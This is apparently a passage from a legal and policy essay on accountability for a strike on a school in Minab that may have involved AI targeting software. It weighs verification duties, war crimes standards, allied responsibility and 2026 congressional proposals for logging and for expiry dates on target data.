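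Neither NATO's nor Britain's published principles specify whether an analyst has to open the original image, how old the supporting data may be, or how many errors reviewers must catch. Of their requirements, traceability is probably the most useful. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command couldn't establish whether software had nominated the target. A headquarters in that position would struggle to claim that its use of AI was traceable.

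### The legal argument over Minab

A state can violate the laws of war without any individual committing a war crime. Lawyers who have written about Minab mostly agree that the United States violated the law, but disagree about how close the failure came to a crime.

Just Security argues that hitting the school and failing to verify the target were separate violations. It says that using such old data on a fixed, visibly civilian building is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch says more bluntly that the US military "clearly did not" take all feasible precautions.

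This part of the case doesn't rely much on hindsight, because staff could have looked at recent pictures before the war. Planners who attacked an ammunition store based on an old record they could easily have checked would have neglected the same duty, even if the record turned out to be right. But a force might hit a school without breaching the duty to verify if the pupils had moved in the day before and no feasible check would have found them.

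According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound, and the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils after the first. If officers could see the result of the first strike and still stop the others, the duty of constant care would have required them to reassess. If all three missiles were already on their way and could not be recalled, the legal question is about how the attack was planned.

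Just Security considers a war crime charge unlikely to succeed under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Even gross negligence isn't enough, and nobody in the targeting process appears to have known that the building was a school. The United States isn't a party to the statute.

Bo agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In Bo's view, the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

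Much therefore depends on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. Recklessness means recognizing a risk and going ahead anyway, while negligence means failing to recognize a risk that one should have recognized. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, and Human Rights Watch counts reckless violations as war crimes. Lawyers usually read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness.

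The inference of recklessness seems too strong on the evidence available in March, when Bo wrote. People can make a terrible mistake with an old record because it never occurs to them that the record might be wrong. But CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed software warnings that intelligence was out of date. If so, they knew about the risk of relying on old intelligence, but a warning about a file's age doesn't show that the building is a school. Investigators would need to establish what the warnings said, who saw them, and whether anyone understood that some of the old sites were probably now in civilian use.

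Dereliction of duty under American military law would be easier to prove. As Just Security explains, prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They wouldn't have to prove that the service member intended to hit a school. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it wouldn't cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors would also have to identify who was responsible for the entry on Minab, and even people familiar with the process couldn't say for certain who that was.

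### When a commander can rely on the intelligence

A commander's best defence is that nobody can personally recheck every target, so commanders have to trust specialists. The United States holds that an attack complies with the law if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Britain has declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the law punished every mistake, it would punish people for not knowing facts they had no way of discovering.

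This defence is strong when the commander has good reason to believe that someone checked the target, but much weaker if he or she knows that nobody has looked at the building for years. In that case, a legal adviser's approval or a high priority score from Maven adds little, because neither requires anyone to look at it again.

It is also hard to excuse weak checks by citing a lack of time when the attacker set the timetable, as in the opening of the Iran campaign. Military advantage counts in deciding what is feasible, and hitting many missile launchers at once may well save lives by preventing retaliation. But if a lack of time excused weak checks for every site on a list, a force could reduce its duty to check by scheduling more strikes.

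### Responsibility for a partner's strike

When one state supplies the intelligence and another fires, each remains responsible for its own conduct. The firing state must itself verify the target, although it may reasonably rely on an ally if it knows what the ally checked. The Dutch working agreement not to question American intelligence before the Hawija strike is hard to reconcile with this duty, because it was plainly feasible to ask how many people lived near the target.

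The supplying state can also share responsibility. Under articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice has treated this rule as customary law.

The knowledge requirement makes it hard to hold the helper responsible for an honest error. If American analysts in Wiesbaden mistook a seed warehouse for an ammunition store and sent Ukraine the coordinates, they wouldn't have known that they were assisting an unlawful attack. The case against them would be much stronger if an analyst had identified the building as civilian and the task force had sent the coordinates anyway. The case is harder to decide if the task force had a serious doubt and left it out of the message, because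 lawyers disagree about whether suspicion counts as knowledge.

The requirement that the act be wrongful for both states could matter when allies have accepted different rules. Suppose Britain used American intelligence for a strike that broke only the protocol's presumption of civilian use. The United States could argue that it had never accepted that rule and so wasn't responsible for assisting. It couldn't make the same argument about the duty to verify, because that duty is customary law.

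Officers who do more than send coordinates may have their own duty to verify targets, because Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. British officers who helped with nearly every part of the strikes on Crimea, including the missiles' flight paths, were arguably planning those attacks. If so, Britain would be responsible for any failure by its officers to verify the targets, even if it knew nothing of a Ukrainian mistake.

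States also have a general duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as requiring states to use their influence over their partners, but the United States rejects such a broad reading. Under the Red Cross's interpretation, an ally that learned its partner kept bombing misidentified buildings would have to use its influence to try to stop it. The United States clearly had such influence when Ukraine wouldn't fire HIMARS without American coordinates, because it could withhold them.

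### Reforms proposed in 2026

In June 2026, committees in both houses of Congress approved versions of the annual defence bill with new rules for military AI. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version after charged debates on subjects including the Iran war. On 8 December both chambers released versions of the whole bill that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), so neither committee's rules had yet become law.

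The committees' AI provisions would do more to record and supervise the use of software than to check individual targets:

| Proposal | How it could have helped at Minab | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory vetting | Another agency might have noticed the school | Not in the House section or the reported Senate provisions |
| Expiry dates for target data | The old entry would have needed a new check before the strike | Commands already set age limits, but neither committee's AI provisions would make them binding |
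| Logs of AI use | Investigators could have traced what the software contributed | In the Senate committee's text, with a more general requirement in the House's |
| Restored civilian-protection staff | A team might have put the school on the no-strike list | Outside the scope of both committees' AI provisions |

The Senate committee's text would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful for measuring a catch rate. The House bill would create a reporting programme for AI incidents and require rules on auditability and traceability.

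The definitions will determine how much these records cover. S.4697, a pending U.S. Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The "or" makes this considerably broader than the usual definition, but the system still has to be a weapon, so an unarmed reconnaissance drone might again not be covered. According to Lawfare, Section 1061 of the previous year's defence act, which is already law, increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. That section may have the same gap.

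The House's section 1513 also requires periodic review of software and its uses, but not of the entries in a target database. An approved version of Maven could therefore still process a ten-year-old description of a school. The Pentagon would have a year after the bill became law to write the new policy, and wouldn't have to suspend any existing programme in the meantime. Another section of the bill aims to make new AI models available on the Pentagon's platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to test how reviewers perform with each one.

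Militaries usually object that such rules would slow forces down. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but that controls shouldn't constrain it unnecessarily. He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Clark points out that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, while an AI system's reasoning may be almost impossible to inspect. If so, some of the time the software saves comes from removing those checks.

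The objection about delay is strongest against compulsory vetting, because even an expedited vote by the intelligence agencies is far too slow when the target is a missile launcher that will leave in an hour. Congress could limit the requirement to fixed sites that staff listed before the fighting began.

Expiry dates needn't slow a strike if staff recheck targets beforehand. Suppose a command has 10,000 listed targets and an analyst takes an hour to recheck each one. Rechecking the whole list once a year would take about six full-time analysts. If the command waited until the week before a war and rechecked only the 1,000 sites to be struck on the first day, it would need 25 analysts working 40 hours each. An expired date would also have to block a strike until someone rechecked the target or a named officer accepted the risk in writing, because commanders had bypassed simple warnings before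 Minab.

Logging takes the least time, because software can record its own suggestions and what each user opened. Logging alone wouldn't stop a bad strike, and someone has to read the records. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure covered systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

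A log could also reveal approvals that involved almost no checking. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the log showed that an officer had approved 50 targets in ten minutes without opening any pictures, it would be hard to argue that the officer had done everything feasible to verify them.
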